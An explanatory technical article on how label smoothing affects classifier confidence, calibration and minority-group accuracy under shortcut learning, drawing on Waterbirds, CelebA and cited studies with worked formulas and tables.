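# Label smoothing and shortcut learning: effects on confidence and on minority-group accuracy

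## What are shortcuts, minority groups and worst-group accuracy?

Shortcut learning happens when a classifier learns to rely on a feature that correlates with the label in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, a program that sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds can classify nearly all of its training pictures correctly from the background alone, because most pictures of gulls show water and most pictures of woodpeckers show trees. A program that does this will classify a gull in a forest as a landbird.

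Label smoothing is a small change to how classifiers are trained. Ordinary training pushes a classifier towards 100% certainty about each label. Label smoothing sets a slightly lower target, such as 95%, so the classifier ends up less confident in its answers. It is not obvious whether this affects how well the classifier recognises gulls in forests, and answering that question requires defining a few terms.

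Here the background is the shortcut and the bird is the core feature, which defines the label wherever anyone uses the classifier. Most papers call the shortcut a "spurious" feature, and *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists "dataset bias" and "simplicity bias" among the other names for the same problem. It also describes pneumonia classifiers that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) describes models that detected a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Those models did poorly on untreated patients, the people a doctor would want them to find.

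A group is the set of all examples that share both a label and a shortcut value. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are minority groups: they are rare in training, and the shortcut points to the wrong label in both. Write acc(g) for the share of group g's test examples that the classifier labels correctly. Then

worst-group accuracy = the minimum of acc(g) over all groups g.

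Average accuracy also has a special meaning in this literature. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, give the usual definition, a weighted mean:

average accuracy = the sum over all groups of (n_g / n) × acc(g),

where n_g counts the training examples in group g and n counts all of them. A group that is rare in training therefore barely moves the average, however many test examples it has.

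### Waterbirds and CelebA hair colour

Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. The test set splits each kind evenly between land and water so that there are enough of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

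For the second benchmark the same team took CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity portraits with annotated traits. Hair colour (blond or not) is the label and gender is the shortcut. They pasted nothing and kept the official split, so blond men are as scarce in the test set as in training. *ExMap* (2024) lists the size of every group:

| Group | Training examples | Share of training set | Test examples |
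|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| Man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

The CelebA shortcut is much stronger for men than for women. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, calculate that 2.0% of the men in the training set are blond, against 24.2% of the women, so being a man is strong evidence of not being blond. Women are more likely to be blond than the overall rate of 14.9%, but about three quarters of them are not, so women without blond hair are common. CelebA therefore has one minority group, blond men, while Waterbirds has two.

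The worst group is usually the smallest one, such as waterbirds on land or blond men, but not always. In a Waterbirds experiment from *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025), test accuracy was 57.0% for waterbirds on land and 35.7% for landbirds on water, even though the training set had three times as many landbirds on water.

Both datasets have flaws that make small differences in accuracy hard to interpret. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so each portrait changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point, and the sampling error on a score near 50% is almost four points. A two-point gain on that group in a single run is therefore very weak evidence of improvement. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, note that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels,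 and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a similar problem with CelebA's annotations. Researchers still use both datasets. For example, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests on Waterbirds.

### How a good average hides a failing group

Suppose a classifier uses only the background, labelling every bird on land a landbird and every bird on water a waterbird. On Waterbirds, it correctly classifies 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, or 4,555 out of 4,795. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it gets every bird in both minority groups wrong. The gap is larger on CelebA, where a classifier that mislabelled every blond man and nobody else would have an average accuracy of 99.1%.

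Real classifiers fall between these extremes. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on a large, general collection of photographs, and trained it further on each dataset in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, it was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. If the worst Waterbirds group was also the smallest, its errors lowered the average by less than half a percentage point.

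Those two worst-group figures are often quoted, but they depend on how the model was tuned. Idrissi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, but they tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one, and the stopping point, with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They got 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. So a new method that scores 80% on Waterbirds is either about twenty points better than ordinary training or about five points worse, depending on how much the baseline was tuned. Evaluating any claim that a technique helps minority groups therefore requires checking the baseline's tuning.

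### Logits, margins and confidence

A classifier's raw output is one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, if a photograph of a waterbird gets a logit of 3 for "waterbird" and 1 for "landbird", the probability of "waterbird" is e³ / (e³ + e¹), which is about 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88.

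Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the labelled class. Here it is −ln 0.88, about 0.13. Plain training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average of this loss over the training set with unsmoothed labels.

With two classes, the predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit, 3 − 1 = 2 in the example, and the loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Confidence is the probability of the class the classifier predicts, right or wrong. If the same waterbird stood in a forest and the two logits were swapped, the margin would be −2 and the confidence would still be 0.88.

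| Margin | Probability of the correct class | Confidence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

The loss shrinks quickly as the margin grows but never reaches zero at any finite margin. Plain training can therefore always lower it further by increasing the margins of correctly labelled examples, even after every prediction is right.

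A regulariser is a change to training that restrains the model, usually to improve its results on new data. Weight decay, mixup and label smoothing are all regularisers. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared model weights. Mixup trains on blends of two examples and their labels. For instance, a blend of 70% gull picture and 30% woodpecker picture gets a target of 70% gull and 30% woodpecker.

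### Memorising the exceptions

A classifier that used only the background could not get its training loss close to zero. On Waterbirds, it could do no better than match the frequencies in the table of groups, assigning 98.4% probability to "landbird" for every land scene and 85.2% to "waterbird" for every water scene. On data with the same mix of groups, these probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that confidence would match the actual rate of correct answers, yet the classifier would be wrong about every minority example. Good average calibration is therefore not evidence that a classifier uses the core feature.

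At that point the 240 minority pictures, 5% of the training set, account for about 72% of the remaining loss. To reduce it, the model can start using the bird, or it can keep the background rule and memorise the 240 exceptions from details unique to each picture, such as a particular twig or patch of light. Memorisation lowers the training loss just as well, but it doesn't help the model classify a new picture of a gull in a forest.

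Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, made the classic case that large models take the second way. An overparameterised model has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. In their main experiments, they gave minority examples extra weight in the loss and varied the size of the model. The narrowest CelebA network could not fit its training data (12.4% error on the worst training group) and had 25.6% worst-group error on the test set. Wide networks had zero training error and lower average error, but their worst-group test error was above 60%. Without the extra weight, model size made little difference to worst-group error, which was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds.

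They argue that training favours the solution that needs the least memorising. They worked this out for a linear model whose inputs are one core feature, one shortcut feature and a large number N of pure noise features. When N is large, the noise in one example is almost perpendicular to the noise in every other. The model can therefore memorise an example by putting weight along its noise, which shifts only that example's score. Each memorised example adds a roughly fixed amount to the squared size of the weights.

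Without a regulariser, prolonged training on separable data converges, up to scale, to the smallest set of weights that gives every training example a margin above a set value. So the two strategies can be compared by size:

- A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the minority examples. Its squared weight size is at most a constant plus a multiple of n_min, the number of minority examples.
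- A model that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all examples, because noise leaves some in every group on the wrong side. Its squared weight size is at least a multiple of n, the total number.

When n_min is much smaller than n, training converges to the shortcut solution because it is the smaller one. This result applies to both plain and reweighted training, which reach the same solution once the model can fit all the training data. The theorem requires a majority share above 99.95%, far more skewed than Waterbirds, but simulations with a 90% majority showed the same pattern. When the team balanced the groups or replaced the shortcut with noise, increasing model size no longer lowered worst-group accuracy.

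This argument assumes that the core feature is noisier than the shortcut, a limitation that Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge. A gull's shape, for example, may be no noisier a guide to the label "waterbird" than the scenery is, just harder to learn. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies that case, using a core feature that fully determines the label but has a smaller scale than the shortcut, so the model learns it more slowly. In the paper's simulation, the shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of training examples. Without noise specific to each example, the model learned the shortcut first, then shifted to the core feature to fit the minority examples, and eventually classified both groups correctly. With such noise, it memorised the minority examples instead and never shifted to the core feature. On this account, a shortcut causes lasting harm only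 when the model can memorise the examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

Image networks may also memorise minority examples. The ResNet-50 models that failed on 40% of one Waterbirds group and 59% of one CelebA group had at least 99.9% accuracy on every group in training, which is consistent with this. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that on CelebA it takes fewer neurons to flip a prediction for a minority example than for others, which suggests that the network stores those examples in a few specialised places. Similarly, You and colleagues found on Waterbirds that switching off up to three neurons changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points in the minority groups and by about 2 points at most in the majority groups. But their network labelled only 48% of landbirds on water correctly even in training, so it had never memorised much of what it got wrong.

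A greater capacity to memorise does not always reduce worst-group accuracy. Pham and colleagues trained networks of many sizes in the plain way, and the larger ones did no worse on the worst group. On Waterbirds, larger pretrained networks did better, and moving from an 18-layer to a 152-layer ResNet cut worst-group error by about 18%. LaBonte and colleagues also found that size generally helps, provided the training data are suitably balanced between classes. Perhaps a large pretrained network already has good bird features, which would make the core feature easy to use. These results suggest that plain training can lead a big model to memorise, but does not always do so.

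Label smoothing limits a classifier's confidence, but it is unclear whether it also limits the use of shortcuts. Without label smoothing, the loss on a waterbird in a bamboo forest gets close to zero only if the classifier gives the image a large positive margin despite the bamboo. Label smoothing removes the reward for very large margins. The classifier might then rely less on the background, or it might just as well keep relying on it and still misclassify the waterbird, only with less confidence.

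## What does label smoothing change in the training target and the loss?

Label smoothing changes only the training target, leaving the images, the network and the cross-entropy formula the same. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* for ImageNet, a benchmark with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They were concerned first about overfitting. Without smoothing, widening the gap between the correct class's logit and the others always lowers the loss, and a network that gives full probability to every training label may not do well on new images. They also suspected, as an intuition, that very large logit gaps make a network slow to adapt, because the gradient for each logit is between −1 and 1.

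With a smoothing strength of ε = 0.1, top-1 error (the share of images for which the model's most probable class is wrong) fell from 23.1% to 22.8%. The gain is small, but label smoothing takes almost no effort to add.

### The smoothed target

An ordinary target is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing mixes it with a uniform distribution over all K classes:

target for the labelled class = 1 − ε + ε/K

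target for each other class = ε/K.

For a waterbird in a two-class problem with ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 for "waterbird" and 0.05 for "landbird". On ImageNet, the same ε gives 0.9001 for the labelled class and 0.0001 for each of the other 999 classes.

Papers define a smoothing of 0.1 differently. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, give the labelled class 1 − s and divide s equally among the other K − 1 classes, so their s equals ε(K − 1)/K, where ε is the smoothing in the formula above. The difference is negligible with 1,000 classes, but with two classes, s = 0.1 gives targets of 0.9 and 0.1, which requires ε = 0.2. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, use both conventions in a single appendix, one for two classes and the other for more. Waterbirds and CelebA hair colour are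 two-class problems, so the same reported value on those benchmarks can mean two different smoothing strengths, one twice the other.

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the label smoothing formula for any fixed distribution over the classes. They suggested the class frequencies but used the uniform distribution in their experiments. On CelebA the two would differ a lot, because uniform smoothing pulls predictions towards 50% blond, while only about 15% of the training portraits show blond people.

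### The ideal margin

Cross-entropy against a fixed target is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the target. In the two-class case with ε = 0.1, the best prediction is therefore 0.95 for the correct class, and the margin that produces it is

ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

The loss at that point is −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or about 0.199, which is its minimum. A training loss of 0.2 is therefore an almost perfect fit with label smoothing, but not without it.

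With more classes, the ideal gap between the labelled class's logit and each of the others is

ln(1 + K(1 − ε)/ε).

For ImageNet with ε = 0.1 this is ln 9001, or about 9.1, and the lowest reachable loss is about 1.01.

| Smoothing strength ε | Ideal margin, 2 classes | Ideal logit gap, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.29 | 11.50 |
| 0.05 | 3.66 | 9.85 |
| 0.1 | 2.94 | 9.11 |
| 0.2 | 2.20 | 8.29 |
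| 0.5 | 1.10 | 6.91 |

The same ε therefore restricts logits much more in a two-class problem than in one with many classes. Copying ε = 0.1 from an ImageNet recipe into a Waterbirds experiment cuts the ideal logit gap to a third of its ImageNet size.

Trained networks end up near these values. Summers and Dinneen used very strong smoothing (s = 0.75) to train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The ideal gap for that setting is ln 3, about 1.10. On test images the logits spanned roughly 1.2, compared with 20 without smoothing. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) plotted the activity of the last hidden layer and found that smoothing gathers the training examples of each class into a tight cluster, equally far from the other classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a cluster that was tight in training spread out on validation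 images. The ideal gap is a target for training examples only, so a new image can have any gap and may be misclassified.

### The gradient, compared with plain cross-entropy

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logit of class k has a simple form:

gradient = predicted probability of k − target probability of k.

In plain training, the labelled class has a target of 1 and a predicted probability below 1, so the gradient on its logit is negative and gradient descent raises the logit. Every other class has a target of 0 and a predicted probability above 0, so gradient descent lowers its logit. The steps get smaller as the margin grows, but they never change direction.

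With smoothing, for two classes and ε = 0.1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the labelled class's logit is the predicted probability of that class minus 0.95. Training therefore raises the logit until the probability reaches 0.95, and lowers it if the probability goes higher. The table compares the two losses. The slope is the change in loss per unit of margin, so training increases the margin when the slope is negative.

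| Margin | Plain loss | Plain slope | Smoothed loss | Smoothed slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.018 | −0.982 | 3.818 | −0.932 |
| −2 | 2.127 | −0.881 | 2.027 | −0.831 |
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.500 | 0.693 | −0.450 |
| 2 | 0.127 | −0.119 | 0.227 | −0.069 |
| 2.94 | 0.051 | −0.050 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.218 | +0.032 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | −0.0003 | 0.400 | +0.050 |

A margin of 8 gives almost zero loss under plain training, but under smoothing it gives a higher loss than a margin of 2. The gradient that shrinks such large margins is only 0.05 per unit of margin at most, while the gradient on a badly misclassified example approaches 0.95.

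Label smoothing changes what a classifier converges to after long training, as Beck and colleagues showed for linear classifiers. Training without smoothing favours the widest margin, and Sagawa and colleagues base their argument about memorisation on this tendency. With smoothing, every example has a finite ideal logit, and training instead favours the classifier whose logits cluster most tightly around that value.

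For normally distributed data, Beck and colleagues prove that the tightest packing comes from Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that maximises the distance between class averages relative to the spread within each class. The smoothing strength then affects the size of the weights but not their direction, and only the direction affects accuracy in a linear classifier without an offset. So even very weak smoothing should change the solution, and making it stronger should add little. They saw roughly this pattern when they trained a linear classifier on fixed ResNet-18 features, using a penalty on squared logits instead of label smoothing. Accuracy jumped when they added the penalty, then levelled off as they strengthened it. Their proofs do not cover networks that learn their own features.

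### A constant penalty on the margin

With two classes, the smoothed loss for a margin m is a weighted sum of the losses for the two possible labels:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε/2) ln(1 + e^(−m)) + (ε/2) ln(1 + e^m).

Since ln(1 + e^m) = m + ln(1 + e^(−m)), the logarithms combine and leave

smoothed loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)) + (ε/2) m.

So label smoothing is ordinary cross-entropy plus a straight-line penalty on the margin. With ε = 0.1, each unit of margin costs 0.05. At a margin of 4, for instance, the ordinary loss is 0.018 and the penalty is 0.2, which gives the 0.218 in the table. The pull has the same strength for every example, whatever its group and whether or not the classifier gets it right. (Spectral decoupling, by contrast, penalises squared logits, so its pull grows with their size.)

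The penalty is negative when the margin is negative. A waterbird that the classifier takes for a landbird with a margin of −2 has a smoothed loss 0.1 lower than its ordinary loss. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, consider this a flaw. They derive the version for any number of classes, in which the added term is

ε × (logit of the labelled class − mean of all logits),

and split it in two. One part shrinks the gap between the labelled class and the classes that score below it. The other part widens the gap to any class that scores above it, and they call this "error amplification". They tested the parts separately on ImageNet with DeiT-Small, a transformer network for images:

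| Added to plain cross-entropy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.21% |
| Full label smoothing | 75.91% |
| Only the part for lower-scoring classes | 75.98% |
| Only the part for higher-scoring classes | 73.63% |

All of the benefit seems to come from the part for lower-scoring classes. The evidence that the other part does harm within ordinary label smoothing is much weaker. Removing it gained 0.07 points, less than the 0.16-point variation Zhou and colleagues report between runs of label smoothing on the same network.

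The name "error amplification" also overstates a small effect. On a misclassified example, the added term favours the wrong class but never outweighs the cross-entropy. Smoothing slows the correction of mistakes much less than it slows the growth of margins that are already well above zero. At a margin of −2, it reduces the push towards the correct class from 0.881 to 0.831 (6%). At a margin of 2, it reduces the push from 0.119 to 0.069 (42%).

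### The pull towards uniform, and the confidence penalty

Szegedy and colleagues split the loss differently:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × cross-entropy with the label + ε × cross-entropy with the uniform distribution.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, describe the two terms as reduced supervision from the data and a regulariser that pulls every prediction towards uniform. This is the same function as cross-entropy plus a margin penalty. The uniform term equals the ordinary cross-entropy plus the labelled logit's lead over the mean logit, so the missing share ε of the cross-entropy comes back and only the penalty remains. (The reading of smoothing as averaged label noise also starts from this mixture.)

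A closely related method penalises confidence directly. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − β × entropy of the prediction.

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. Pereyra and colleagues showed that this confidence penalty and label smoothing differ in the direction of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that depends on their order. Label smoothing penalises KL(uniform, prediction), while the confidence penalty uses KL(prediction, uniform). Their formula for label smoothing has a minus sign before the divergence, apparently by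 mistake. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020) print it with a plus in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*.

The direction matters most for extreme predictions. Meister and colleagues prove that the label smoothing penalty becomes infinite if any class gets zero probability, while the confidence penalty stays finite. With two classes, the gradient that Pereyra and colleagues give for the entropy leads to a slope of

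(1 − p)(β m p − 1),

where p is the probability of the correct class. This also has an ideal margin, at the point where m × p = 1/β. A β of about 0.36 puts it at 2.94, the same as label smoothing with ε = 0.1. But at a margin of 8 the confidence penalty's slope is only about 0.0006, against 0.05 for smoothing, so it barely resists once a classifier has overshot. For misclassified examples the two also work in opposite directions. At a margin of −2, the confidence penalty strengthens the push towards the correct class from 0.881 to about 0.96, because moving towards an even split raises the entropy.

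Neither label smoothing nor the confidence penalty is clearly better in practice. Pereyra and colleagues compared them on six benchmarks. The confidence penalty did better at predicting the next word of English text, with a perplexity of 74.7 against 76.6 (lower is better), and label smoothing did better at recognising speech sounds, with an error rate of 21.6% against 22.0%. Meister and colleagues thought this comparison had tried too few penalty strengths. When they searched more finely, the two methods performed about equally well. On a German-to-English translation task, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 35.7 without a penalty, 36.9 with the customary smoothing of 0.1, 37.2 with tuned smoothing and 37.5 with a tuned confidence penalty. The best smoothing strength on this task was about 0.33, well above the customary 0.1.

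### Where label smoothing is in use

Label smoothing spread quickly beyond image networks. Müller and colleagues report that it raised the original Transformer's BLEU score in translation from 25.3 to 25.8 and cut the word error rate in speech recognition from 8.9% to 7.0% or less. The translation model's perplexity got worse, rising from 4.67 to 4.92. Perplexity depends on the probability given to the correct word, which smoothing is designed to hold down.

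*Label Smoothing++* (Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li, 2025) describes label smoothing as one of the standard ways of training neural networks. Its gains in accuracy are modest and uneven. Zhou and colleagues found that it raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9% for a ResNet-50 and from 74.4% to 76.1% for DeiT-Small. On CIFAR-100, Chhabra and colleagues report a gain of 1.4 points with a ResNet-18 and a loss of 0.3 points with a ResNet-34.

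Training recipes for image models in 2026 mostly still use the 2015 smoothing value of 0.1. *TailProp* (2026) and *SF-Mamba* (2026) both use it to train new architectures on ImageNet. *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it for models from several transformer families, and *Masked Swingers* (2026) uses it to fine-tune a network pretrained on unlabelled images. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) includes it in what the paper calls the "standard DeiT-style setup".

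*Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) uses ε = 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.1 for CIFAR-100, to regularise the 100-class task more strongly. The higher value lowers the target for the labelled class from 0.955 to 0.901. However, the ideal gap between the labelled class's logit and the others rises from 5.3 to 6.8, because the number of classes increases tenfold while ε only doubles.

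Most of these recipes also use mixup and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. Both also soften the targets, often by more than label smoothing does. For the blend of 70% gull and 30% woodpecker, mixup alone sets the target for "waterbird" at 0.70, and smoothing with ε = 0.1 moves it only to 0.68. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of a training algorithm, switches all three on or off together, so their individual effects can't be determined from its results. Zhou and colleagues turned mixup and CutMix off in their DeiT-Small runs, and Xia and colleagues avoided them throughout, to control the training targets.

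Xia and colleagues add that label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that some papers use it without mentioning it, and that many pretrained models in public collections were trained with it. Experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA usually start from an ImageNet-pretrained network, so a Waterbirds baseline fine-tuned without label smoothing may still start from a network pretrained with it.

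## What does label smoothing do to a classifier's confidence?

Label smoothing lowers confidence even in a classifier that fits its data perfectly, but in that ideal case it doesn't change any decisions. Suppose some photographs are so blurry that birds looking like this turn out to be waterbirds 80% of the time. Call this true probability η. The smoothed target for "waterbird" is 1 − ε + ε/K on a share η of these photographs and ε/K on the rest, which averages to

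(1 − ε)η + ε/K.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average target, so a perfectly fitted model outputs exactly this softened probability, as Xia and colleagues point out. With two classes and ε = 0.1:

| True probability of "waterbird" | Output for "waterbird" | Output for "landbird" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The output increases linearly with η, with the same slope and intercept for every class, so the most probable class stays the most probable. Anyone who knows ε can recover η by subtracting ε/K from the output and dividing by 1 − ε.

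With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, label smoothing therefore cannot change accuracy in any group. Such a model would have no shortcut problem when the bird is clearly visible, because a gull is a waterbird whatever the background. Any effect on minority-group accuracy must come from limited data, limited capacity or the course of optimisation. Many models fit a limited training set, and the loss influences which one training produces. A model with limited capacity can't match every target, so changing the loss changes which examples it fits badly. Training may also stop long before it reaches the ideal solution.

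The same formula applies to a classifier that uses only the background. Its best outputs on Waterbirds were 98.4% "landbird" for land scenes and 85.2% "waterbird" for water scenes. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers them to 93.6% and 81.7%. Both are far above 50%, so the classifier would still misclassify all 240 minority pictures.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with confidence p, a share p is correct. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

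ECE = the sum over all bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

For example, suppose a classifier makes 60% of its predictions with confidence 0.95 and gets 90% of those right, and makes the other 40% with confidence 0.70 and gets 75% of those right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. The first bin is overconfident and the second is underconfident, but both gaps increase the ECE.

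By this measure, smoothing makes a perfect model worse. When the answer is certain, the ideal smoothed output with ε = 0.1 is five percentage points too low with two classes and about ten points too low on ImageNet. Smoothing can improve calibration only if the model would otherwise be too confident, which is common in modern networks. Müller and colleagues measured this on three tasks and compared smoothing with a simpler remedy, temperature scaling:

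| Task and network | ECE, plain training | ECE, plain training and temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (ε = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (ε = 0.1) |
| English-to-German translation, Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (ε = 0.1) |

After training, temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, which is usually chosen to give the best calibration on held-out data. With T = 2, a margin of 4 becomes 2, and confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.881. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so every prediction and every group's accuracy stay the same. Temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE in all three rows of the table even though it can't correct any misclassified image, so better calibration is not evidence of better minority-group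 accuracy.

Label smoothing also changed calibration much more than accuracy. The Inception-v4 network's accuracy was 80.9% with or without it. But smoothing does more than rescale the logits. In the translation experiment, rescaling the logits of the model trained without smoothing improved its BLEU score slightly, but not to the smoothed model's level. Smoothing could therefore still affect accuracy on minority groups.

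Smoothing can also improve calibration on unfamiliar data without improving accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested ResNet-50 models on CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. Smoothing cut ECE from 0.260 to 0.158. The error rate was 35.4% without smoothing and 35.9% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Tight clusters and lost similarity

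When smoothing packs each class into a tight cluster, the network loses information about how individual examples differ. Müller and colleagues illustrate this with two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench. Without smoothing, some poodle pictures lie closer to the tench cluster than others, but in a network trained with smoothing they all lie at nearly the same distance from it.

They also estimated how much the difference between two logits reveals about which training picture produced it, using 600 pictures of aeroplanes and dogs. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing. Late in training it was only slightly above ln 2, the value at which the logit difference reveals the class and nothing more. For a two-class problem such as Waterbirds, this would mean that the margin on a training picture of a gull no longer shows whether the gull was on a beach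 or in a forest. (Some theory links such low variation in a model's outputs to reliance on shortcuts.)

The loss of information matters for distillation, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, Müller and colleagues used a teacher regularised with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The teacher had a test error of 0.67% and its student 0.74%. Replacing dropout with label smoothing lowered the teacher's error to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%.

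In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) later disputed how general this is. They reproduced the tight clusters on ImageNet but found that the lost information mostly concerned classes that are easy to tell apart. The two poodle clusters moved further from each other, which should make them easier to separate. Students of smoothed teachers had a higher training loss but similar or better validation accuracy. Shen and colleagues concluded that the teacher's accuracy matters most, whether or not the teacher was trained with smoothing. So there is good evidence for the clusters, but not for the claim that they make a network a bad teacher.

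Tight clusters are also part of a pattern called neural collapse. Late in training, a network's features for each class converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. In ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues found that smoothing lowered the variation within classes from 0.331 to 0.254 on validation images. They then froze the networks and trained a new linear classifier on their features to label CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 81.4% with features from the network trained without smoothing and 74.6% with features from the smoothed one.

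This could affect group benchmarks, because most of their classifiers start from ImageNet-pretrained networks. If pretraining has already discarded useful detail about birds, a linear classifier on frozen features can't recover it. Updating the whole network may avoid the problem. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-Small networks to label every pixel of a scene, pretraining with smoothing gave a slightly higher score than pretraining without it (42.4 versus 42.1 on a measure of overlap with the correct regions). Smoothing can also help classifiers tell similar birds apart. It raised accuracy at naming species from 80.9% to 82.0% on CUB-200-2011, the photograph collection that supplied the birds for Waterbirds.

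### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

People can use a classifier's confidence to decide when to ignore it. In selective classification, the system accepts predictions above a confidence threshold and passes the rest to a person, such as a doctor. Coverage is the share of predictions it accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. Only the ranking of predictions by confidence matters, so if every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one, some threshold separates them, however badly calibrated the confidences are.

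A classifier can therefore be good at calibration but poor at ranking, or the reverse. If it is right 80% of the time and its confidence is always 0.80, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which predictions are wrong. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether methods that improve calibration also help to catch errors, and found that most of them made errors harder to catch.

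They measured ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, label smoothing lowered AUROC from 90.8% to 81.9%. This happened even though the smoothing was weak. The labelled class had a target of 0.95 and the other nine classes shared the rest, which corresponds to ε of about 0.056. Across six network designs on CIFAR-10, AUROC fell by 2.5 to 8.9 points. On CIFAR-100 it fell less, by about two points for the ResNet and about one point each for a wide ResNet and a DenseNet.

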